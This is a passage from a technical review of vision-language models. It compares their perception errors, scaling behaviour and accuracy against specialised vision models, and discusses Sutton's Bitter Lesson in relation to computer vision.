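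By this measure, the necessary information was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Probes make mistakes, so the team also compared the probe's results on the original images with its results on versions in which the evidence was harder to see. This gave cautious lower limits of 77.5 and 61.0 percent.

They then increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the information as when it had not, which suggests that the probe detected information the model could use. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved accuracy in four model families without training by highlighting the image regions that contained the evidence.

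These results appear to conflict with the high error floor for attributes in Zhao and colleagues' study, probably because the images differ. Zhao and colleagues used benchmarks that test small details an encoder can easily miss in very large photographs, while Veikherman and colleagues asked about annotated objects in ordinary pictures. They tested only one size of each model, so their results do not show whether larger models make better use of the information.

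Probe results can overstate how much a model gets from an image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined questions on which six models kept the same answer after the image changed. Probes on each model's own encoder distinguished changed images from unchanged ones with an accuracy 0.66 to 0.71 higher than the rate at which the models changed their answers. But a probe that guesses between two options is right about half the time, so much of that gap would exist even if the encoder had captured nothing about the change. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless researchers also test it with the image removed.

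### Expectations that override the image

Sometimes a model answers from what it knows about the world rather than from the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got none right. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) similarly found that many models shown classic visual illusions kept giving the same answer after the image had changed enough to make that answer wrong.

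Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a larger test from 554 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal image and one with an altered feature, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The counts are mostly small, so that counting itself is not the difficulty. People answered 98.9 percent of the normal images and 97.5 percent of the altered ones correctly. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 percent on the normal images and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1 percent of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4 percent, so the usual number made up about three quarters of their errors on these images.

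Models gave the usual number 64 to 67 percent of the time when the altered image lacked a part, compared with 22 to 36 percent when it had extra parts. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectation of the usual number must have come from recognising the bird in the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to weaken these expectations:

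- Blurring everything except the features to be counted raised average accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points.
- Increasing attention to the relevant part of the image raised the average of the 14 open models by 3.3 points.

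Each method helped a little, and none came close to human accuracy. The attention result suggests that unused information explains only some of the errors, although the researchers tried a limited number of settings.

Size helped somewhat. Accuracy on the altered images rose with the number of parameters in three of the four open families that had several sizes, and fell in Gemma 3. But the commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse than the best open ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9 percent, but scored 47.5 percent on altered ones, compared with 64.6 percent for the open model Gemma-4-31B. These tests ran with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores slightly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

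The newer scores are far above the 2.12 percent from 2025, but the tests differ. CounterCount covers many easier subjects, such as houses and flags, and its main version is multiple choice with four options. Models scored 46.8 percent when they had to give the number without options, so multiple choice explains little of the difference. On altered insects and other bugs, they scored only 20 percent.

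### Tasks that scale well, weakly or in reverse

In the table, "scale" means a larger language model unless the entry mentions visual tokens.

| Task | Effect of scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | Improves well | Error floor of 0.001 for every type of scene (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Identifying objects | Improves well | Mean error floor of 0.044 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| University exam questions with images | Improves well | Qwen3-VL rose from 41.6% at 2B to 64.2% at 235B (Saxena and colleagues) |
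| Mathematics with pictures | Improves well | Qwen3-VL rose from 57.2% to 81.5% (Saxena and colleagues) |
| Science diagrams | Improves well | Qwen3-VL rose from 76.6% to 89.5%; inverse scaling in 9 of 611 comparisons (Saxena and colleagues) |
| Finding tiny details in large photographs | Improves well with more visual tokens | Gains of 30 and 42 points in two 8B models on V* Bench (Zhao and colleagues) |
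| Spatial relations | Improves weakly | Mean error floor of 0.213, and 0.58 in surveillance scenes (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Counting | Improves weakly | Mean error floor of 0.250 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Colour and other attributes in high-resolution images | Improves weakly | Mean error floor of 0.432 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Counting altered features of familiar things | Improves weakly | Rose with size in three of four families, but Gemma-4-31B reached only 64.6%, against 97.5% for people (Alzahrani and colleagues) |
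| Reasoning about aerial images | Barely improves | Error floor of 0.78 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Completing a jigsaw | Worse at some larger sizes | Qwen3-VL scored 84.0% at 4B and 62.0% at 32B; reversals in three families (Saxena and colleagues) |
| Judging camera movement between views | Worse at some larger sizes | Qwen3-VL-8B beat the 32B model by 22.6 points; reversals in all four families (Saxena and colleagues) |
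| Telling real photographs from fakes | Worse at some larger sizes | InternVL3.5-2B beat the 30B mixture-of-experts model by 22.7 points; reversals in three families (Saxena and colleagues) |

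## Do general models now beat specialised vision models?

General models now beat specialised vision models at some tasks, mainly those that depend on understanding what is in an image. In a systematic comparison in 2025, the best chat models trailed specialists at every standard vision task tested. By September 2026, the strongest chat model was ahead of specialists at detecting objects and at outlining an object from an indirect description. Specialists still lead, often by a wide margin, at measuring distance, restoring damaged images and interpreting many medical and satellite images. They also generally need much less computation.

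### The 2025 comparison

A segmentation model labels every pixel, while a chat model returns text, so nobody could score the two directly on the same test. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) solved this in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* by breaking each visual task into small questions that a chat model can answer. They tested seven general models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

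For detection, the procedure works like a game of hide and seek:

1. Ask the model which objects the image contains.
2. Take one of them, say a sheep, divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid, and ask of each cell whether any part of the sheep is in it.
3. Discard the empty cells and repeat with what remains, using a finer grid to trim the edges.
4. Stop when only the sheep is left. The edges of the remaining area are the box.

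For segmentation, an algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into patches called superpixels, and the model then names what each patch shows. The model did badly when it saw only the patch's outline on the full image, so the researchers showed it each patch three times: cropped closely, with some of its surroundings, and within the whole picture. For depth, they picked random pairs of patches, asked the model which was farther away, and calculated the depths that best fitted all the answers. These procedures helped a great deal. On detection, GPT-4o scored 17.7 when asked directly for the coordinates of a box, and 60.6 with the grid.

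They also make every answer coarse, because all the pixels in a patch get the same label and the same depth. A low score could therefore come from the method rather than the model. To separate the two, Ramachandran and colleagues put the specialists through the same procedure. In segmentation, for example, each patch got the label that the specialist had given to most of its pixels. The specialist's remaining lead over the chat model then reflects how much better it interprets the image.

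| Task | Leading specialist | Specialist under the same constraint | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ImageNet accuracy) | 90.9 | not needed | 77.2 |
| Detection (precision at 50% overlap) | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 |
| Segmentation (overlap with the true regions) | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Finding all pixels of one object | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Depth (% of pixels within 25% of the true distance) | 79.5 | 57.6 | 46.1 |

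The constraint barely lowered the detection specialist's score, so it explains almost none of GPT-4o's 30-point deficit. On depth, it lowered the specialist's score by 22 points, and even perfect answers to every question would have scored only 57.1 under it. This reduced GPT-4o's deficit from 33 points to about 12. But a model shown a blank image scored 37.5 by guessing, and GPT-4o scored less than halfway between that and the constrained specialist's score.

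The general models did worst at judging which way surfaces face. On the left-right direction, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the truth at −0.14, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for the constrained specialists. Models that reason before answering, such as o3, did noticeably better on geometry.

The detection test was easier than detecting objects in most real scenes, because Ramachandran and colleagues used only images with at most one object of each kind. They also tested the general models on photographs posted online after the models' release. The models performed well on these, so their scores are unlikely to come from memorising test images seen in training.

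### The same question with 2026 models

A year later, chat models no longer needed the grid. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general models on 34 visual abilities. The models wrote boxes as coordinates and outlines as polygons, and they produced some of the depth maps by writing code.

Two of the specialised models in this study reappear in most recent comparisons. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that detects, outlines and tracks everything in an image or video that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". *Depth Anything 3* (2025) describes a model that recovers the depth and layout of a scene from one or more photographs.

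| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Next-best general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 89.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 (Rex-Omni) |
| Segmentation from an indirect description | 81.3 | 70.9 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with a language model) |
| 3D object detection | 17.3 | 13.8 | 16.8 (WildDet3D) |
| Human pose | 75.2 | 52.5 | 83.6 (ViTPose++) |
| Segmentation in video | 84.5 | 57.9 | 91.0 (BEE) |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.44 (Depth Anything 3) |
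| 3D reconstruction error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 | 0.61 (VGGT) |
| Image restoration (decibels) | 17.7 | 17.5 | 30.7 (MIRAGE) |

The scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the images and measures differ, but the change in who leads on detection is striking. It is weaker evidence against specialised vision models than it appears, because Rex-Omni is itself a multimodal language model that writes out coordinates. The result mostly shows newer language models beating an older one that developers had tuned for detection. The test was also lenient, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by half. On segmentation, the test measures reasoning as much as drawing, and the specialist score comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works out what the description refers to, paired with SAM 3, which draws the outline.

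General models also differ widely from one another. Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1 on detection, less than half Astra's score, but was second on segmentation. Only Astra and Qwen 3.8 Max beat the detection specialist, and only Astra beat the segmentation specialist.

The gap in image restoration is the largest in practical terms. Decibels are logarithmic, so a deficit of 13 dB means roughly 20 times as much squared error. The general models use an image generator for this task, and its results look convincing but are not faithful to the original. When Astra brightened one dark photograph of a bowling alley, it showed five pins where the original had four, added pins to an empty lane, and changed the text on a banner.

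An agent that can run code can find edges or outlines with standard image-processing software, so a good score does not always mean that the model perceived them. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this workaround. The agent looks at an image, with no limit on zooming in, and writes a program that draws the answer. The researchers run the program on a machine with no copy of the image, so every line it draws must come from what the model saw.

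Ten models attempted 54 tasks under this rule in November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2. All ten scored 14 to 36 points higher on recognising what was in the image than on drawing it accurately. The models did much worse on real images than on computer-generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40.8 on the 14 tasks with real images and 73.8 on the other 40, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25.4 and 72.4. The two sets contain different tasks, so the source of the images may not be the only cause of the gap.

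Specialist methods, which could read the pixels directly, were only a little ahead on some tasks. RAFT, which tracks how each pixel moves between two frames, scored 60.3 against 57.4 for the best agent. Where no specialist existed, general-purpose 3D methods scored between 0.03 and 7.1 on tasks such as drawing the floor plan hidden behind furniture. Individual results in this benchmark are unreliable because 49 of the tasks have one test input, each model tried each task once, and only seven of the 34 specialist methods matched their task exactly.

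### Veo 3 and the problem of reading its answers

Writing polygons is a workaround for models that answer in text, but an image or video generator can draw the mask directly. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* tested Google's Veo 3 and showed that it can do this to some extent without being trained for the task. Robert Geirhos, who worked on those tests, writes in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues that Veo can also locate keypoints, change an image's style and trace routes through graphs. He adds that later studies found similar abilities in other video generators, including open ones.

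In these demonstrations, the general models did not beat specialists. According to *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, generators such as Veo 3 fall short on standard benchmarks partly because they do not follow the requested format exactly. If a user asks for a mask in pure yellow and gets several shades, software can't reliably turn the picture back into a mask. Ramachandran and colleagues saw related faults in masks and depth maps from GPT-4o's image generator, which invented objects and drew shapes that did not line up with the original photograph.

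Generating video is also an inefficient way to answer a question about one picture. Each Veo answer was an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second, so the model generated 192 frames when a single mask would have been enough.

### Vision Banana: teaching an image generator the format

In April 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether general models mainly lacked the right output format. Its researchers trained Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, a little further on visual tasks whose answers are pictures, and called the result Vision Banana. It uses the same parameters for every task, and only the instruction changes.

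The researchers mixed the new examples into the generator's original training data at what they call a very low ratio, but they give no figure. Google's own models labelled the web images used for segmentation. The depth examples came entirely from computer-generated scenes, where every distance is known exactly. None of the examples came from the training sets of the benchmarks the researchers later used.

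#### How a mask becomes a picture and back

When the task is to label every pixel, the instruction assigns a colour to each category, such as red for cats, pink for locks and yellow for everything else. The model draws the picture, and a simple program then gives each pixel the category whose colour is closest. Because the categories are ordinary words, users can ask for anything they can name, including "cat ears" or "the patterns on the wall".

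Separating individual objects is harder, because nobody knows in advance how many colours the picture will need. The instruction therefore names only the object and the background colour, and the model picks a different colour for each object. Generated pictures contain slight colour drift and blurred borders, so the decoding takes several steps:

1. Mark every pixel that is close to the background colour as background.
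2. Group neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour.
3. Delete groups smaller than 0.02 percent of the picture, or about 210 pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image.
4. Delete thin slivers along the borders of objects, where the generator has blended two colours. A group counts as a sliver if shaving one pixel off its edges leaves less than a tenth of it.
5. Join separate groups of the same colour if they are close together, since a lamppost may hide the middle of a car.

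#### How a depth map becomes a picture and back

Distances run from zero to infinity, but colour values have fixed limits, so the researchers first squeeze each distance *d*, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1. With the settings they chose, the formula reduces to

f(d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

The scale converts a distance of 2 metres, such as to a kerb, to 0.31. A wall at 10 metres becomes 0.75, and a church at 80 metres becomes 0.99. Half of the scale covers the first 4.1 metres because accuracy matters more for nearby objects, for example when a robot reaches for a cup.

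The number then sets a position on a path from black to white along the edges of the cube of red, green and blue values. This path has several times as many levels as the 256 in an ordinary greyscale picture. To decode a pixel, the software finds the point on the path nearest to its colour, reads off the number and solves the formula for *d*. One of the researchers tried this with a phone photograph of the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto. The decoded distance to a marked point was 13.71 metres, compared with 12.87 metres on Google Maps.

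#### Results against SAM 3 and Depth Anything 3

The segmentation scores measure how well the predicted masks match the true ones. The depth scores give the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is within 25 percent of the true distance.

| Test | Vision Banana | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Objects from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
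| Objects from an indirect description (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Every object matching a phrase (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 (with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 54.1 (SAM 3) |
| Indoor depth (NYU) | 94.8 | 96.3 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Indoor depth (DIODE) | 91.7 | 83.8 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Indoor and outdoor depth (ETH3D) | 93.5 | 91.7 (Depth Anything 3) |
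| Depth in driving scenes (KITTI) | 91.5 | 95.3 (Depth Anything 3) |

On depth, the two models win two tests each. Vision Banana has a slightly higher average, 92.9 against 91.8, even though Depth Anything 3 also receives the camera's internal measurements, such as its focal length.

Vision Banana's clear weakness in depth estimation is driving scenes. It trailed on KITTI and scored 64.3 on nuScenes, another driving dataset, where the specialist UniK3D scored 84.0. The colour scale it uses to represent distance may be part of the reason. A 25 percent error in distance corresponds to 5.4 percent of the scale at 2 metres but only 0.9 percent at 50 metres, so the same small error in colour causes a much larger error in distance for faraway objects.

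In segmentation, Vision Banana's lead over SAM 3 depends on using benchmarks from outside SAM 3's own project. SAM 3 wins on SA-Co/Gold, which comes from the same project as its training data. The Google researchers point out that some of the benchmark's reference masks came from SAM models, which favours SAM 3's style of outline, whereas Vision Banana tends to draw slightly smaller and finer masks. That can't explain the result in crowded scenes, where SAM 3 scored 61.1 and Vision Banana 34.4. Vision Banana sometimes merged separate objects or missed them. It also needed Gemini to decide whether the object was in the picture, because the researchers had not trained it to draw an empty mask.

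Specialised models trained on a benchmark's own examples remain well ahead on two of these tests. SegMAN, a segmentation network, scores 84.2 on Cityscapes, beating Vision Banana by over 14 points, and X-SAM scores 83.8 on RefCOCOg, beating it by 10. A company that needs to segment one kind of scene and has labelled examples of it would still do better with a specialised model.

The extra training did little harm to the generator's original abilities. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5 percent of the time for images generated from text and 47.8 percent of the time for edited images, both close to the 50 percent expected from two equally good models. This supports the researchers' view that the generator had already learned about shapes and distances, and mainly had to learn how to express them. However, nobody outside Google can inspect Nano Banana Pro's original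 training data, so it is unclear how much the model had already been trained to do this.

### Two open models that answer in text and pictures

Two projects from July 2026 tested whether the approach works outside Google. Both started from BAGEL-7B, an open model that can read and generate text and images. SenseNova-Vision, by Han and colleagues, gives some answers as text and others as images. In *MODUS*, Ye, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convert in any direction between 15 kinds of data, including photographs, depth maps, edges, detection boxes and captions.

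Both projects used a lot of data. Han and colleagues released 50 million training examples, only part of what they used, and Ye and colleagues assembled 29 million images with matching labels. Training MODUS took 5,664 GPU-hours.

| Model | Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-Vision | Detection in crowded scenes | 66.8 | 58.3 (Rex-Omni) |
| SenseNova-Vision | Locating text in photographs | 49.5 | 28.1 (Rex-Omni) |
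| SenseNova-Vision | Segmenting all objects and surfaces | 48.8 | 55.9 (PSALM) |
| SenseNova-Vision | Indoor depth error, % (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 (MoGe-2) |
| SenseNova-Vision | 3D reconstruction from several views | 72.2 | 80.9 (VGGT) |
| SenseNova-Vision | Camera position and direction | 77.3 | 89.6 (Depth Anything 3) |
| MODUS | Finding a described object | 54.5 | 50.4 (Grounding DINO) |
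| MODUS | Depth error (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.249 (Depth Anything 2) |
| MODUS | Error in surface direction, degrees (lower is better) | 19.9 | 16.4 (Marigold) |

The pattern resembles the one for chat models. Both open models beat specialists at finding things but lose to them at geometry, by a little on depth from one image and by more on 3D reconstruction and camera position. They show that it is possible to build a broad and capable vision model without Google's resources.

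SenseNova-Vision beat Vision Banana on street scenes (71.2 against 69.9) and on objects identified from a description (80.3 against 73.8). It was far behind on indirect descriptions (63.2 against 79.3), but Vision Banana had Gemini's help there. Their depth scores are not comparable because Han and colleagues stretched and shifted each predicted depth map to fit the true one before scoring it, while Vision Banana was scored on its distances in metres.

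Both projects also relied on specialised models for their training data. Han and colleagues used MoGe-2, which narrowly beats their own model on indoor depth, to fill in missing depth measurements and create new ones. Ye and colleagues labelled their images with Depth Anything, Marigold, SAM and several other specialised models. A model that learns depth from another model's estimates usually inherits its mistakes and adds some of its own, so it is not surprising that MODUS trails Depth Anything 2 and Marigold.

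Adding visual tasks slightly reduced performance on some other tasks. SenseNova-Vision scored 79.0 on MMVP, the test of similar pictures, compared with 83.3 for BAGEL. It improved slightly at generating images from text, while MODUS fell from 0.86 to 0.81 on GenEval, a benchmark for this task.

### Medical, industrial and satellite images

General models are furthest behind on images that few people look at. The table gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the best general model on all four tasks in the study by Rasheed and colleagues.

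| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 (RadVLM) |
| Identifying cell nuclei in tissue samples | 23.8 | 57.1 (HoVer-NeXt) |
| Outlining described objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 (RSRefSeg 2) |
| Locating organs in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 (M3D-LaMed) |

On the tissue samples, Astra could often find and outline a nucleus but named the wrong type, especially for rare or similar-looking types. The specialist is also far from perfect, given that people score 82.0 on this test. General models did well at answering questions about medical images, where Astra scored 86.0, but medical knowledge evidently does not give a model a pathologist's skill at recognising nuclei. The 3D scans are the exception in the table, but the specialist there is a 2024 model built on Llama 2, an old language model.

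The widest gap between a specialist and a general model was on retinal images in MarrBench. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network common in medical imaging, scored 97.5, and the best agent scored 18.8. The agents were severely handicapped because they had to redraw the answer from memory with a program that could not read the image. But they had the same handicap on the optical-flow task, where the best agent nearly matched RAFT.

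MarrBench has little data on industrial inspection, but one task asked for the defects on a circuit board that had an unwanted solder bridge and a flaw in a thin trace. Gemini 4 Argon marked both and scored 97.8. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked only the bridge and scored about 54 each. Gemini looked at the board 70 times, at different magnifications, and Claude looked seven times. The missed flaw may therefore have had more to do with how thoroughly the agent searched than with what it could see. A factory would also need to know how often each model misses a defect over thousands of boards.

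### Speed and cost

The strongest practical argument for specialised models is speed, which accuracy tables don't show. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, and a chat model that reasons before answering is too slow for a car or a sorting machine. The three leading agents in MarrBench took an average of 29 to 47 steps per task and looked at 26 to 94 views of the images, and most tasks had a time limit of an hour. Those were evaluation runs, and nobody would use this setup to inspect a production line, but they show how much processing the agents used to reach their scores.

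The Google researchers acknowledge that Vision Banana takes significantly more computation than lightweight specialised models and call this an essential hurdle for practical use. The grid method for chat models has the same problem, because finding a single sheep takes many separate requests.

Spending more to run Astra also improves its results unevenly. Rasheed and colleagues compared the cost of running Astra with different settings, but did not compare it with the cost of running the specialists. Letting Astra use tools added 4 to 20 percent to the cost. Making it reason for longer raised the cost by as much as 13 times, sometimes for only a small improvement. Astra needed this longer reasoning to match and narrowly beat the specialist at 3D object detection.

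General models have largely caught up with specialised ones on accuracy in reading documents. Astra read text in images correctly 98.1 percent of the time, against 98.0 for people, and all six models in the study beat the human score on documents and charts. The main reasons to use a small dedicated document reader are therefore price and speed, at least for clean pages. Specialised training still helps with finding text in photographs. On ICDAR15, a test of text in everyday scenes, the general model Qwen3.5-9B scored 11.4, Rex-Omni scored 28.1, and SenseNova-Vision, which was trained on large numbers of such examples, scored 49.5. All three are small enough to run on a company's own hardware, so the differences come mostly from training, not size.

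MarrBench found similarly uneven results on page layout. On a page with 28 text blocks, Gemini 4 Argon separated them all and scored 99.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol labelled headers as body text and scored 18.0.

General models can also use specialised models as tools. When Rasheed and colleagues gave Astra access to such models, it became substantially better at finding objects in satellite images. Segmentation models helped it count, and depth models helped it compare distances. In such a system, the general model interprets the request and the specialised models take the measurements.

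### What the best specialists are made of

SAM 3 specialises in one family of tasks, but its developers built it much as others build general models. Carion and colleagues used a pipeline for producing labelled data in bulk, which they call a data engine, to collect examples covering 4 million concepts in images and videos. The examples include hard negatives, which are phrases that nearly fit a picture but describe something that is not in it. A rule hand-crafted to recognise one concept, such as a school bus, would not help with the others. SAM 3 was twice as accurate as earlier systems at finding everything that matches a phrase.

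Specialised depth models have a similar history. Han and colleagues attribute the success of the Depth Anything series to strong pretrained visual features and large amounts of data. Developers adapted image generators to create Marigold and Lotus-2, which estimate depth and surface direction. The 3D model VGGT uses DINOv2, a pretrained encoder, to turn photographs into tokens.

Developers rely on pretraining for two reasons. Labels for dense tasks are expensive because a person or a program has to mark every pixel, and a network that already recognises objects and surfaces needs fewer labels. A specialised model also has to handle whatever its users photograph, and no labelled dataset for a single task is as varied as the web.

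Many specialised vision models now include language models. X-SAM attaches a segmentation module to one, and RadVLM, the X-ray specialist, is a vision-language model. SAM 3's score on SA-Co/Gold rose from 54.1 to 61.2 when Carion and colleagues added a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 that only judges whether the requested object is in the picture.

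## Should specialised vision methods be expected to lose?

Some specialised vision methods will probably lose to general ones, but others have lasting reasons to exist, depending on what makes them specialised. Networks with human assumptions built into their design tend to fall behind once general networks have enough data to learn what those assumptions provide. Small, fast models and methods whose accuracy people can check are harder to displace. Developers also increasingly use general models to build small specialised ones, which can stay useful even when a general model is more accurate.

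### The Bitter Lesson as an argument

The best-known case against specialised methods is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. The argument has three premises:

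1. Compute keeps growing. Its price has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the amount they have now.
2. General methods can use the extra compute. Sutton names two that seem to improve without limit as compute grows: learning, and search, which tries out many possibilities.
3. Built-in human knowledge stops helping. It improves results at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more compute.

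The conclusion applies to the long run. Sutton accepts that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so a team with one computer and a deadline next month may be right to use it.

The evidence is historical. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down how chess works. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, early researchers looked for edges, simple 3D shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Sutton wrote that deep networks had replaced these methods and kept only convolution and a few similar assumptions. A year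 later, the vision transformer dropped most of those assumptions.

Sutton chose these four examples, and two are board games. The rules of Go are completely known, so a program can turn computation directly into training data by playing against itself. Vision has no real equivalent. Computer-generated scenes, such as those used to train Vision Banana to estimate depth, come closest, but they contain only what their designers put in.

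Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton's essay. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. On the "soft" reading, methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. The history supports only the soft reading, and Sutton doesn't think that scaling language models is enough. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he calls them a dead end. According to the interviewer's summary, this is because they can't learn on the job, so even very large ones would need a new architecture.

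The essay also compares methods rather than models, and a general method can produce a model that does only one thing. SAM 3, for example, is a specialised model produced by the kind of large-scale learning Sutton recommends. The Bitter Lesson therefore predicts that SAM 3 will beat hand-written rules for outlining objects, but it doesn't predict whether a chat model will beat SAM 3.

### Will the separate vision tasks disappear?

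Vincent Sitzmann, a vision researcher at MIT, applies the lesson to the tasks themselves. He expects systems trained end to end from perception to action to absorb what remains of today's computer vision. One network learns the whole path from camera images to, say, a robot's movements, without being told to compute a depth map. If the robot needs distances, the network will learn to represent them in whatever form works best for the task. Depth estimation would then fall out of use as edge detection did, since both are intermediate steps that made sense to the people who chose them.

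Robert Geirhos draws a different forecast from the same essay. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, he cites Sutton to support the view that large video generators will take over the separate vision tasks, with one model doing them all. Sitzmann instead expects many of the tasks to vanish. Vision Banana, a single model that does several tasks, seems closer to Geirhos's forecast.

*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision*, a reply to Sitzmann from the vision laboratory at Brown University, first objects that vision has uses besides action. Engineers use it to measure objects, artists to make 3D scenes for virtual reality, and cognitive scientists to record how animals behave. In these cases the measurement or the 3D scene is the product, so a system that hid it inside a network would be useless. This seems right, and it limits Sitzmann's forecast to robots and similar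 machines.

The second objection is the group's argument that shape is a physical property, whereas Sitzmann calls it a hand-crafted representation. Only the formats that store it, such as meshes and point clouds, are human inventions. The group adds that ordinary photographs are also reconstructions, because a typical camera sensor records only one colour at each position and software fills in the other two. If computing something from measurements makes it hand-crafted, then 2D photographs are hand-crafted too.

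This is a good defence of 3D data, but it only partly answers Sutton, who lists space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, because the real world is endlessly complicated and researchers write down simple versions of it. A network can learn from 3D scans, or produce them, without violating the Bitter Lesson. Sutton's warning applies to building a particular account of 3D space into the network's design.

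On robots, the Brown group concedes that Sitzmann may be right about narrow tasks such as navigation and simple picking and placing. They doubt that the same approach will work for skilled use of hands, because even large amounts of single-camera video contain too little information about contact and force. They expect progress to come from 3D recordings, simulation and touch sensors. Nobody has yet tested this at the scale of the largest video models.

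### An invented example of catching up

Suppose that a general model follows the invented scaling law from the first section,

error = 0.05 + 0.40/N^0.25

with N in billions of parameters, and that a specialist has an error of 0.10. At 256 billion parameters the general model's error is 0.15, and anyone comparing the two would choose the specialist. The models tie when 0.40/N^0.25 equals 0.05, which requires the fourth root of N to be 8, so N = 4,096, or about 4 trillion parameters. Beyond that size the general model wins.

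If the error floor is 0.12 instead of 0.05, the error at 4,096 billion parameters is 0.17, and no larger model can get below 0.12. The specialist therefore has the lower error at every size. The table also includes two floors between these values. Its figures are based on model size and training data growing in equal proportion, so that compute grows with the square of model size, and on compute growing fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models.

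| Floor | Parameters needed to match the specialist | Compute compared with the 256-billion model | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,096 billion | 256 times | 3.4 years |
| 0.08 | 160,000 billion | 390,000 times | 8 years |
| 0.09 | 2,560,000 billion | 100 million times | 11.4 years |
| 0.12 | never | never | never |

When the floor is close to the specialist's error, a difference of one or two points in the floor can add years to the forecast. A fit to a few models gives only a rough estimate of the floor, so such forecasts are fragile.

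The specialist may also improve. If its developers reduce its error to 0.08 while the general model is still catching up, the general model with the lowest floor needs about 31,600 billion parameters instead of 4,096 billion, and the wait grows from 3.4 to 6 years. If the specialist's error falls faster with scale than the general model's, the general model may never catch up.

Both kinds of floor probably occur in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found floors near zero for reading text and high ones for recognising colours. But a floor depends on how the model is trained and used, and better data, sharper images or a new training objective can lower it. An estimate that a general model will never match a specialist therefore applies only to scaling up the same method.

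### Specialised by built-in assumptions

Sutton's third premise applies most directly to networks with built-in assumptions about their subject. *Volume Transformer* (Yilmaz, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3D scans of rooms, where the task is to label every point as one of 200 categories, such as chair or wall. The leading specialised network, PTv3, compares each point mainly with its neighbours and processes the scene at several resolutions. The paper's network, Volt, is almost a plain transformer. It cuts the scene into 10-centimetre cubes, treats each cube as a token, and lets every token attend to every other.

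They then improved the training of both networks one step at a time. The scores measure overlap with the correct labels.

| Training, with each change added to the ones above | Volt (plain) | PTv3 (specialised) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| More varied distortions of the training scenes | 32.9 | 35.5 |
| Stronger measures against memorising | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| Copying a convolutional network's predictions | 36.2 | 35.8 |
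| More datasets | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| A larger model | 40.0 | 37.5 |

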